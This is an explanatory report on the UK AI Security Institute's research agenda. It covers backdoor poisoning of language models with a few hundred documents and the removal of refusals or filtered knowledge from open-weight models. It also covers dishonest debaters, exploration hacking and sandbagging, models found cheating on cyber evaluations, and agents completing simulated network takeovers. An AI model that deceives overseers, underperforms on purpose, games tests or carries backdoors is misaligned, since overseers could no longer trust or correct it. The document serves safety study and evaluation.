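Before 2025, researchers who studied poisoning during a model's initial training usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more data, so under this assumption they are harder to poison. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To control 0.1 per cent of that, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of typical length.

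Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models from scratch. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

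The backdoor was deliberately harmless. It would make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably degraded.

Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

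Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In these experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples.

The finding is limited because a 13-billion-parameter model is small compared with the leading commercial models, and the behaviours were simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in initial training would survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The researchers also pointed out that the defender can inspect both the dataset and the finished model after the attacker has acted.

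Developers can't rely on the size of a dataset to dilute bad data. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, notes that models learn from vast amounts of public internet text, so almost anyone can create the kind of content used to poison them. A defence has to work even when only a few hundred documents among many millions are malicious.

The study was a joint project of the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Nicholas Carlini, a senior adviser on the study who was by then at Anthropic, had co-written the 2021 list. Anthropic says its Alignment Science team, which had compiled the company's list of research directions, was also a partner. Carlini and the team link the institute to two earlier lists. However, the study came out five months after the agenda, so although it is evidence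 of collaboration on a shared problem, it doesn't show where the institute got the question.

### Harmful knowledge in open-weight models

Many safeguards stop working once a developer publishes a model's parameters. A person who runs the model on their own computer can leave out any external filter and fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses. In the RAND interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra said her team found this "pretty trivial and low-cost" for the open-weight models it tested. She added that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards a biological attack, because an attacker would still have to obtain materials and then build, test and release the agent.

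One remaining option is to make sure that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. A developer can try to remove it after training, which is called unlearning, or keep it out by filtering the training data. The AI Security Institute asked for methods that remove a narrow harmful capability without damaging others, and said it was studying "whether feasible solutions exist" for misuse of open-weight models. Open Philanthropy's condition for unlearning was that even an attacker with full access to the parameters could not recover the information. A method that met this condition and left the model's other abilities intact would be a feasible solution for open-weight models.

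The UK AI Security Institute's August 2025 post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* divided the options into safeguards built into the model, safeguards released alongside it, and procedures such as staged release. The institute's safeguards team gave each technique a best-guess rating and picked out two as most important. The first, curating the training data, lowers the risk of releasing a model. The second, the full-access audit, lets testers alter the model as an attacker would, so that the developer learns the worst case before deciding whether to release it.

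According to the post, researchers also did not know how harmful abilities emerge from the contents of the training data, or what happens inside a model to make its lack of harmful knowledge last. Methods for training a finished model to resist tampering worked poorly, because a person could undo them in minutes with a few dozen examples.

The institute's confidence in filtering rested partly on its own research. For *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project with the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered dual-use material out of the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, which the institute described as more than ten times better than defences added after training, with no significant loss of general performance. Casper said in a University of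 Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

That claim was too strong. In October 2026 a group that included several of the institute's researchers calculated that the 10,000 steps would take about ten hours on one high-end chip and cost roughly $50. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to use it, and some attackers would not. Even so, a safeguard can be ten times harder to remove than its rivals and still be cheap to remove.

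The estimate comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights. Some already leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution, but nobody had measured how the durability of that precaution changes with model size.

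The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data, then compared them on viral and non-viral proteins. One test measured how well a model ranked the effects of mutations, using a correlation score in which 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Gain in the ranking score from the smallest model to the largest | Viral proteins | Non-viral proteins |
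|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the data | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| Trained without viral proteins | +0.071 | +0.231 |

The filtered models gained almost all of the improvement from larger model size on non-viral proteins, but only 36 per cent of it on viral proteins. Filtering therefore mainly affected viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size.

Maiwald and colleagues restored the filtered models' performance by continuing to train them on the proteins that filtering had removed from their data, and measured how much computing this took. The most expensive case, the model with 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one chip, or $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, and they thought it might become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They could set lower and upper limits on the cost at only three of the five sizes, which is too few to show how fast it would rise.

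They trained each model only once, and their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Their estimate also leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data, although most of the relevant protein data are public. A model trained without data on a family of viruses did not gain much skill with it from data on other families, so restricting access to the data might work where filtering alone does not. The other fallback is to restrict access to the models. On the day the institute announced the protein result, it also published a test of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to a model may not stop people from recreating it.

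The adopted question now has its own open-problem lists, which people from the institute have helped to write. Maiwald and colleagues cite *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, from January 2025. Its authors include Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal, who both appear as institute researchers on later papers, and Ben Bucknall, who co-led the 2024 list on technical AI governance. Their collaboration predates the agenda, though Bucknall's 2024 list covers a different subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sets out 16 challenges. Four of its authors were at the institute, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and another was Dan Hendrycks, who led the 2021 list.

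### Eliciting a model's full abilities

Decisions about safeguards depend on knowing what a model can do, and a low score does not prove that the model lacks an ability. For example, a model asked to analyse a compiled program may fail because it has no tool for reading such files, and succeed once it has one.

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues asked for ways to discover abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow. The AI Security Institute had the same aim when it asked for techniques that show the most a system can do, partly because policymakers and developers might otherwise underestimate how soon advanced abilities will become widely available. The institute faces an extra constraint because it has limited time to test models before release, while outsiders can keep improving their use of a model for months afterwards.

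One of the institute's objectives connects this work with open-weight models. Anyone can alter these models, so testers can push them much further than models they can reach only through a company's service. This lets testers learn how much performance the usual testing methods miss.

Too much tuning can also mislead. If testers adjust their prompts and tools until a model passes particular tasks, the score may overstate how well the model would do on new ones. The institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, and it planned to estimate the money and expertise that different kinds of user would need to reach the same performance. That estimate matters because an ability that only a specialist team can draw out poses a different risk from one that any user will find.

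### Making evaluations scientifically sound

Even a well-tuned test can give an unreliable number if the tester runs it only a few times. If a model attempts a long task five times and succeeds once, its measured success rate is 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent. With ten successes in 50 attempts, the measured rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to between 10 and 34 per cent. For tasks that take an agent many hours, running 50 attempts is often impractical.

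In earlier lists, Dafoe (2018) asked how to measure and forecast AI progress, and Reuel and colleagues (2024) asked for the technical means to assess a system on behalf of those who govern it. In its agenda, the institute asked for measurements that are "accurate, robust, and useful in decision making", and for ways to predict what a new model can do before anyone tests it.

The institute released HiBayES, its framework for pooling evidence across tasks by hierarchical Bayesian modelling, in the same month as the agenda. A simplified version of the method takes one line of arithmetic. Let s be the number of successes in n attempts, m the average success rate on related tasks, and k the number of attempts that the evidence from those tasks is worth. The estimate is then

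(s + k × m) / (n + k).

In the example, s is 1 and n is 5. If the model succeeds on related tasks 60 per cent of the time, and this evidence counts as ten attempts, the estimate becomes (1 + 6) / (5 + 10), or 47 per cent, and the plausible range narrows to between 23 and 71 per cent. The related tasks affect the estimate less as the tester gathers more data on the task itself. With ten successes in 50 attempts, the same formula gives 27 per cent, much closer to the measured 20.

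The value of k determines how strongly the related tasks influence the estimate. A hierarchical model estimates k from the data. If the tested model's success rates on the related tasks are all close to 60 per cent, a new task probably resembles them, and k is large. If the rates are scattered, the related tasks are a poor guide to the new one, and k is small. With k at 2 instead of 10, the estimate for one success in five falls to 31 per cent.

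Pooling can make a safety test underestimate a new dangerous ability. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 10 per cent on some dangerous kind of task, then succeeds in four out of five attempts at a new task of that kind. With k at 10, the formula gives (4 + 1) / (5 + 10), or 33 per cent, rather than the observed 80 per cent. If the model really has acquired a new ability, the estimate stays too low until the tester runs more attempts. Pooling each task with the right related tasks reduces this error, and the institute planned a statistical framework that takes account of a task's difficulty and content as well as the model's design and training.

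Test-time compute, the amount of computing a model uses while it works on a task, also affects the result. Testers usually cap it to control costs, and an agent that reaches the cap counts as having failed. In the agenda, the institute named test-time compute as a key focus of its work on predicting performance, especially for agents on long tasks. Early in 2026 it published evidence, gathered with the security company Irregular, that agents have higher success rates on cyber tasks when given larger budgets. In mid-2026 it reported more broadly that raising the cap changes the measured capability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the frontier appears to move.

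Testing models under a low spending cap could mislead a government that tracks trends in AI progress. As an invented example, suppose that under a low cap an older model solves 10 of 40 tasks and a newer one solves 14. Under a cap ten times higher, the older model solves 12 and the newer one 24. Progress looks slow in the first test and fast in the second. A government that relied on the low cap would have little warning of what people could do with the newer model by spending more.

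Higher caps also make the problem of few attempts worse. If a tester has a fixed budget and each attempt uses ten times as much compute, 50 attempts become five, and the range around a 20 per cent success rate widens to the one at the start of this example. Testers have to choose between a precise estimate of a restricted model and a vague estimate of an unrestricted one. Pooling results makes this trade-off less severe. So does optstop, a tool the institute released in 2026, which keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is already precise or stable enough. The summaries of this work on the institute's blog describe its direction but don't give the size of the effects.

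None of these statistics help if an agent succeeds by cheating, because that raises the success rate without showing the ability the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The institute had asked in its agenda for diagnostic tools that go beyond success rates, and it has since released software, including Inspect Scout and Transect, for studying the full record of an agent's work. It has also published a statistical framework for judging the reliability of AI graders, which its tests of criminal misuse depend on.

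### AI control

Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and Google DeepMind all published lists in the months before the agenda that asked how to keep an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to. The institute adopted this question unchanged. It concentrated on AI systems that developers use inside their own companies, because such systems may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure.

### What the adopted questions share

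Researchers can study each of the six questions on existing models, and developers can act on the answers. A company can strengthen its filters after its safeguards fail a test, check its data more carefully after a poisoning study, or change its decision to release a model because of better measurements. By contrast, many of the questions that the institute restated concern systems more capable than any that exist, or changes in society that no single company controls.

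The method of comparison may explain some of this pattern, because a question's aim and measure are more likely to stay the same when researchers can already run the test and agree on what counts as success. Developers also have limited time to act on practical questions. For open-weight models, that time ends at release, because the company can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

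## How did the agenda restate the alignment problem?

The earlier lists described alignment, in various forms, as the problem of making a capable AI system pursue the goals people intend. The institute's alignment team instead asked what argument would justify trusting a particular system trained by a particular method, then looked for the steps in that argument that nobody can yet support.

### From a goal to a list of gaps

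The team picks a promising way of training AI systems, writes a safety case sketch for it, marks the claims that lack evidence, and rewrites each gap as a problem for an existing field. Learning theorists, who study the mathematics of how systems learn from data, can work on whether training settles on the best available strategy. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, can work on whether a lie can take less computation to produce than to refute. Cognitive scientists can study whether human judges tend to make the same mistakes. These specialists needn't understand the whole safety case to solve their part.

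In its post of 7 May 2025, UK AISI justified this method as a way to coordinate researchers. The value of one alignment result often depends on others. For example, a theorem about a training method is of little use if the method is too expensive to run. Because these dependencies are hard to see, researchers drift towards problems that are elegant or easy to test and neglect others that matter more. A sketch shows the dependencies, and the institute later used the gaps it found to decide what to fund through its Alignment Project.

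Geoffrey Irving set much of this direction. He joined the institute in April 2024 as a research director, became its chief scientist, and left in 2026 to co-found Resolution, an alignment nonprofit. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that the institute formed a safety case team soon after he arrived and later split it up because the risks were at different stages. Companies had already deployed safeguards against jailbreaks, so the institute could test them by attacking them. Alignment had no agreed threat and no finished defence, which helps explain why the team began with a written argument.

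*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that this work uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the practice. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Alignment researchers, according to the paper, have mostly used it to justify a system after development. That would be a serious fault in a safety case that a company wrote shortly before a release, but it matters less for the institute's alignment sketch, which concerns a system that nobody has built and serves mainly to guide research.

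### Why honesty came first

The alignment team chose honesty because many routes from a misaligned system to large-scale harm involve deception, and a system that hides what it knows can defeat other safety measures. People could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would do damage, and could use it for further alignment research with less fear of sabotage. UK AISI also thought honesty was more tractable than other parts of alignment because it is fairly easy to define and sometimes possible to check.

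Honesty has proved hard to define. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as giving correct answers, but an answer can be honest without being correct. Suppose someone asks a system whether a surprising experimental result will hold up, and the evidence is mixed. If the system reports its real estimate, 60 per cent, it has been honest whether or not the result holds up. AISI's problem list for complexity theorists, *Computational Complexity Theory*, acknowledges that the institute's current theorems concern correctness and guarantee nothing about questions that have no perfect answer. It asks for a formal definition of honesty that would require a system to give its genuine best guess.

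This focus also changed the earlier question about deception. Anthropic had asked for ways to detect it, but the alignment team wanted a training process in which honesty is the best strategy, and a proof that it is.

### What a guarantee leaves open

The proof the team has in mind is an asymptotic guarantee, which the AI Security Institute defines as a proof that if a process such as training has converged, meaning that it has settled, then some claim about the system will hold. For example, the share of heads approaches a coin's true rate as the number of tosses grows, but the theorem doesn't establish whether 50 tosses were enough. An asymptotic guarantee about an AI system likewise needs separate evidence that the training got far enough.

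The team saw this as a middle course between relying on experiments with today's models, which may not predict the behaviour of much more capable ones, and seeking a complete formal proof of a large system's behaviour, which is probably out of reach.

Even a successful guarantee would usually be for an accuracy of 1−ε, where ε is a small error rate. Suppose ε is one in 10,000 and a company's system gives a million answers, of which 1,000 concern something critical, such as the security of its servers. About 100 answers will be wrong, and accuracy will be 99.99 per cent wherever those errors fall. If they fall at random, there will probably be none among the critical answers, since the expected number is 0.1. If the system can choose where it errs, all 100 can be among the critical answers, making one in ten of them wrong.

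Standard learning theory treats the errors as random. Buhl and colleagues instead assumed that a hostile and highly competent system had chosen every error, and looked for a setting where that would still be tolerable. They imagined an AI agent doing research in an offline data centre. Its developers send it a question, and it works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, before returning something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The safety argument is that sabotaging the research would take more bad actions than the system could get away with in one run.

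For instance, suppose that sabotage takes five well-placed errors and that a run contains 2,000 actions. At one error per 10,000 actions, a run has 0.2 errors on average. However, five errors in one run and none in the next 24 would give the same average. Buhl and colleagues rely on frequent retraining to keep the error rate down and on the resets to stop a system from spreading sabotage over several runs, but neither fully rules out sabotage within a single run.

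They also suggest a formula for the total harm. Let D be the most harm that one action can do, k the delay before retraining, and T the total number of actions. The harm is then at most of the order of

D × k × √T + D × ε × T.

If T grows a hundredfold, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold. Over long use, most of the possible harm therefore comes from the errors that training never removes.

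This applies only to low-stakes settings, where a few errors cannot do great damage. Buhl and colleagues concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not operate in such settings. They hope earlier systems, used carefully, could help with the research needed for later ones.

### Debate

The training method in the sketch is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about the answer to a question while a person judges, and that the winner receive the reward. Christiano and Amodei had also co-written the 2016 list. Buhl and colleagues cite that list as a source for the problem of scalable oversight, and they report that their sketch formed the basis of the agenda's alignment section.

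*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described a problem in which people knew the right answers and lacked only the time to give them. The institute's 2025 agenda addresses behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge, so more of their time would not be enough.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows how a debate might help in such a case. One system writes a long piece of software and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the writer traces through the function to defend it. The reviewer disputes a step that depends on a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company is running a different version, so the judge has to check only the version number.

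*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debaters follow a single path because the complete argument may be far too long to write out. If every claim rests on ten smaller claims and the argument is six levels deep, there are a million claims at the bottom, and the judge sees only one of them.

The 2018 paper tested debate only on a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported fixing several faults in the rules before meeting one they could not fix. A dishonest debater could often build a long, plausible argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater could say only that a flaw existed somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that anyone who really knew of a flaw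 would point it out.

Prime numbers provide an example of these obfuscated arguments. Suppose that a number is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. A quick test shows that the claim is false without revealing either factor, and finding a factor is so hard that some encryption depends on it. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater has to guess, with a one in ten chance of being right, and the dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten again. After six rounds, the chance of having followed the false claim every time is one in a million, so training would need about a million debates to reward the honest side once.

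The agenda cites *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) on this problem. The paper's rules let an honest debater win with a manageable amount of computation, but the debater has to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge, rather than follow a single path. In the software example, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

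### The prover and the estimator

The 2025 rules keep the single path and give the two debaters different jobs. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one whose probability it disputes, and must state whether the estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on the chosen claim until a person judges the last one. The prover earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

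In the prime number example, the estimator can be certain that exactly one of the ten claims is false while giving each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The argument must then fail, but neither the estimator nor the prover can locate the false claim. The prover will therefore usually pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it repeats the tactic, the error shrinks to about one point. The dishonest prover gets almost no reward, even though nobody finds the factor.

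The weakness is that some honest arguments look much the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts cause only small changes in the probability of the conclusion. They measure stability with a number, ρ, which is lower for more stable arguments. Suppose someone claims that most studies find a drug works, and 80 of 120 studies do. The claim fails only if at least 20 of those 80 are wrong. If all 80 are equally suspect, each needs a 25 per cent chance of being wrong before the claim is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten necessary steps, a 10 per cent chance of error in each step can be enough, so ρ is 10. With 100 steps, ρ is 100.

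If the prover's argument is less stable than the rules allow, the estimator can win even when the argument is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this error as the safer one, because the rules can't distinguish a sound but unstable argument from a false one that has been obfuscated. Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. If ρ is 4 at each of six levels, a useful signal takes about 4,000 debates, compared with a million under the older rules. For mathematical proofs, which depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the proof and keeping debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

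The guarantee has other limits. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so in practice each step could use only a few smaller claims. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the true answers, and nobody could run it. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator remains open.

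An early version of the main theorem contained an error caused by the way the paper defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version contains the repaired proof. A safety case that relied on the original theorem would have had a central flaw that readers might easily have missed.

In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast on global problems, Irving said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He added that the problem could affect any method in which AI systems help to supervise AI systems, so abandoning debate would not avoid it.

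### Four claims and their gaps

Buhl and colleagues set out four claims that a developer would have to defend to rely on debate, and they acknowledged how much was missing.

| Claim | Support proposed in the sketch | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate well | Further training brings little improvement, and a proof shows that efficient players exist | No method yet shows that the system tried its best strategies |
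| A system that debates well gives mostly correct answers | A proof about the rules of the debate, and tests of human judges | Little is known about stability in practice or about judges' shared biases |
| Its error rate stays low in use | Training continues while the system works | This fails where a single error matters |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | A restricted setting, and estimates of how many bad actions serious harm would take | Subtle sabotage over a long period might go unnoticed |

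The claim about correct answers needs an indirect argument because nobody can check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, too long to run in practice, that explores every argument and counterargument and shows each path to a judge. They would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process is usually right. Either step could fail. An experienced researcher may know that a project is unpromising without being able to break the reasons into small claims. A dishonest debater may use the same word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part would miss it.

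The paper gave no evidence on stability, or for the hunch that a system deliberately underperforming in training is the main danger to the first claim. It concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

### Older questions in new places

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei warned that debate would not solve distributional shift or safe exploration, two of the five problems on the 2016 list. The institute's agenda covers both because its debate safety case would fail otherwise. The safety case depends on the error rate staying low in use, and distributional shift could raise it.

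The problem of safe exploration changed more. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described the risk that a system would do something dangerous while exploring, whereas the alignment team is concerned that a system may explore too little. For example, a model trained through debate might know a strong counterargument but never use it, so training would never reward it. This behavior, called exploration hacking, would make training appear to have converged while better strategies remained, and the asymptotic guarantee would not apply.

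Buhl and colleagues had no reliable test for whether a trained system is holding back, but they suggested several approaches. One is to let a trusted model attempt each task many times and keep its best attempt. If the trained system does worse than this, it is probably holding back. Another is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back.

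Getting a system to explore more could worsen the 2016 problem of harm during training, since the system will also try more actions with unknown results. The 2018 paper noted that training by debate could be unsafe even if the finished system were aligned. None of the agenda's six alignment objectives concerns harm done during training.

The alignment team narrowed interpretability to a specific problem it calls eliciting bad contexts, which means finding the inputs or circumstances that would make a system behave maliciously. Researchers could do this without reconstructing everything the network computes. Other teams could meanwhile design training methods that assume the problem will be solved. A solution would also help researchers test for exploration hacking and build training examples that resemble real use.

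### The open problems and their critics

The UK AISI team's post of 7 May 2025 ends with a longer list of problems than the agenda's, with seven empirical and seven theoretical. It also points to further theory problems from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The team acknowledged that many of the problems were not yet concrete enough to work on.

The empirical problems mostly involve testing the assumptions of the safety case, such as whether debate works with people and current models, whether small changes in the inputs disrupt its results, and whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice. Another empirical problem is training models to underperform deliberately so that researchers can practise detecting it. The theoretical problems include defining honesty, making unstable arguments stable, and relaxing the stability requirement for accidental mistakes, which should do less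 damage than deliberate ones.

One problem appears on both sides of the list. A request such as "write a program that sorts these files" has a vast number of correct answers, and a malicious system could choose one that leaves an opening for a later attack. A judge who checks only correctness would approve it. The team wants a method that makes the system choose randomly among good answers, so that it can't use the choice for a hidden purpose.

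The team proposed testing oversight methods through sandwiching, in which a person with limited expertise works with an AI system on a task and an expert then checks whether the pair matched the expert's own performance. This tests a method on tasks where someone can still verify the result. The team warned that such tasks may be unusually easy to oversee.

A commenter on the post doubted that debate would lead to alignment but thought the exercise had still produced useful problems. The team agreed that it was important for some of the problems not to depend on debate. Finding bad contexts and preventing exploration hacking would help with many training methods, while theorems about the prover and the estimator would lose most of their value if debate failed.

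Experiments have not settled the matter. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate had made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when both had much the same information. Most of the experiments had used the same set of reading questions and shallow debates. In the 2026 interview, Irving said that debates between current models lose accuracy after a few exchanges and then break down, whereas people can argue for hours. A failed debate today may therefore show only that the models are too weak, and a success may not carry over to stronger ones. He considers this a reason to do theory, which can describe systems nobody can build yet.

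The same commenter questioned whether a notion such as systematic human error can be formalised, because in a detailed enough model of a person, every error has a cause and is in that sense systematic. A full definition might therefore be as hard as the alignment problem itself. The team replied that it would assume only that judges are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions, without trying to describe the errors. It would then change the rules of debate to report uncertainty whenever errors in that fraction could reverse the answer.

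As a simplified example, suppose judges may be wrong on any ten questions. If 70 judgements support a conclusion and 30 oppose it, changing ten still leaves a majority of 60 to 40, so the conclusion holds. If the conclusion depends on three particular judgements, the system reports that it is unsure. The team admitted that this still requires a large assumption about people, though a weaker one than assuming that their errors are unbiased.

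The size of ε is then crucial, because a high value would leave most answers uncertain. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) states a pessimistic conclusion in its title. It gives language-model debaters two plans for each speech, one setting the evidence and conclusion and the other the style of reasoning, so that the style can vary while the facts stay the same. If style alone changes judges' minds, a debater can learn to exploit this, and the judges' errors will occur where they do the most damage.

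The Australian AI Safety Institute has also worked on debate, collaborating on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which cites the British institute's debate safety case. Irving still works on debate at Resolution, but as one of several approaches. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that no single bet in alignment is "all that likely to work".

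## How did the agenda restate questions about misuse, loss of control and social harm?

On misuse, loss of control and social harm, the earlier lists mostly covered properties of models, such as hidden abilities or a tendency to seek power, and of societies, such as poor decision-making. In its agenda, the institute restated these as questions about who could do what harm, by which steps, and how much AI would add to what people can already do.

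The agenda turned an earlier worry about cyberattacks into a question of measurement. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues noted that hacking takes specialised skill, and that this barrier might fall sharply if people could train models to hack. They proposed building defences, such as models that detect intruders or find and repair weaknesses in code. The AI Security Institute planned to measure how far the barrier had fallen by giving cyber tasks to people with little skill, some with access to AI models and others with only the internet, and comparing the results. Better defences would have served the 2021 aim without showing how much more an unskilled attacker could do with AI.

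AISI kept some of the defensive work. It planned to study whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In July 2026, its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* described using current models to look for mistakes in the setup of the institute's own cloud platform.

### Which step does AI make easier?

Like the criminal misuse team, the cyber team begins with threat models, which it develops with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. For each scenario, it lists the abilities a model would need and the expertise a person would need to draw them out. One objective is to find the bottlenecks that hold attackers back.

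Suppose a gang must complete three stages of an attack, with an 80, 80 and 10 per cent chance of success at each. If the stages are independent, the gang succeeds in about 6 per cent of attempts. A model that made the first two stages certain to succeed would raise the overall rate to only 10 per cent, while one that raised the third stage to 50 per cent would raise the overall rate to 32 per cent. A model's high score on tasks that criminals already find easy is therefore weak evidence of danger.

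The institute uses different tests for different attackers. Automated tests show what a model can do alone. Expert probing also shows the least human help an agent needs to finish a task, and uplift studies measure how much a model helps less skilled people.

AISI's clearest uplift figure comes from biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a study in which people without expertise wrote laboratory protocols for work with a virus. Those who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

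Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the figure doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 per cent of the AI group would have. If only 5 per cent had, the AI group's rate would have been about 20 per cent. The institute gave the ratio without the underlying rates, and the practical danger depends on the ratio and those rates. It also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding may partly reflect diligence, since a careful novice might ask more questions and make fewer mistakes.

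### From single skills to a whole attack

A test of one skill can't show whether an agent could carry out a whole attack. In the agenda, the institute promised cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an agent has to complete a long sequence of actions. If an agent has the same independent probability p of completing each of 32 steps, it completes them all with probability p³². That is about 27 per cent when p is 96 per cent and about 52 per cent when p is 98 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can often try again, but it shows how a small gain in reliability at each step can nearly double the number of completed attacks.

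In December 2025 AISI published results for the first three of nine stages in one cyber range. Models were getting better at the easiest of the three but rarely completed the other two. Four months later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run of a range called "The Last Ones". Its 32 steps go from first reconnaissance to full takeover of a simulated company network with about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that they would take a person 20 hours.

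Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Soon afterwards the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The institute has a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

| Model | Published | Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | Complete runs of "Cooling Tower" |
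|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 7 to 65 per cent for three successes in ten, and 26 to 88 per cent for six in ten. The South Korean outlet Digital Today reported the institute's figure for GPT-5.5 as two in ten, but the institute's later post gave three in ten. It is much safer to conclude that some models can now complete the whole sequence, which none could do a few months earlier.

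The ranges are easier than many real targets. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The failure on "Cooling Tower" was also hard to interpret, because the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network before it reached the industrial equipment.

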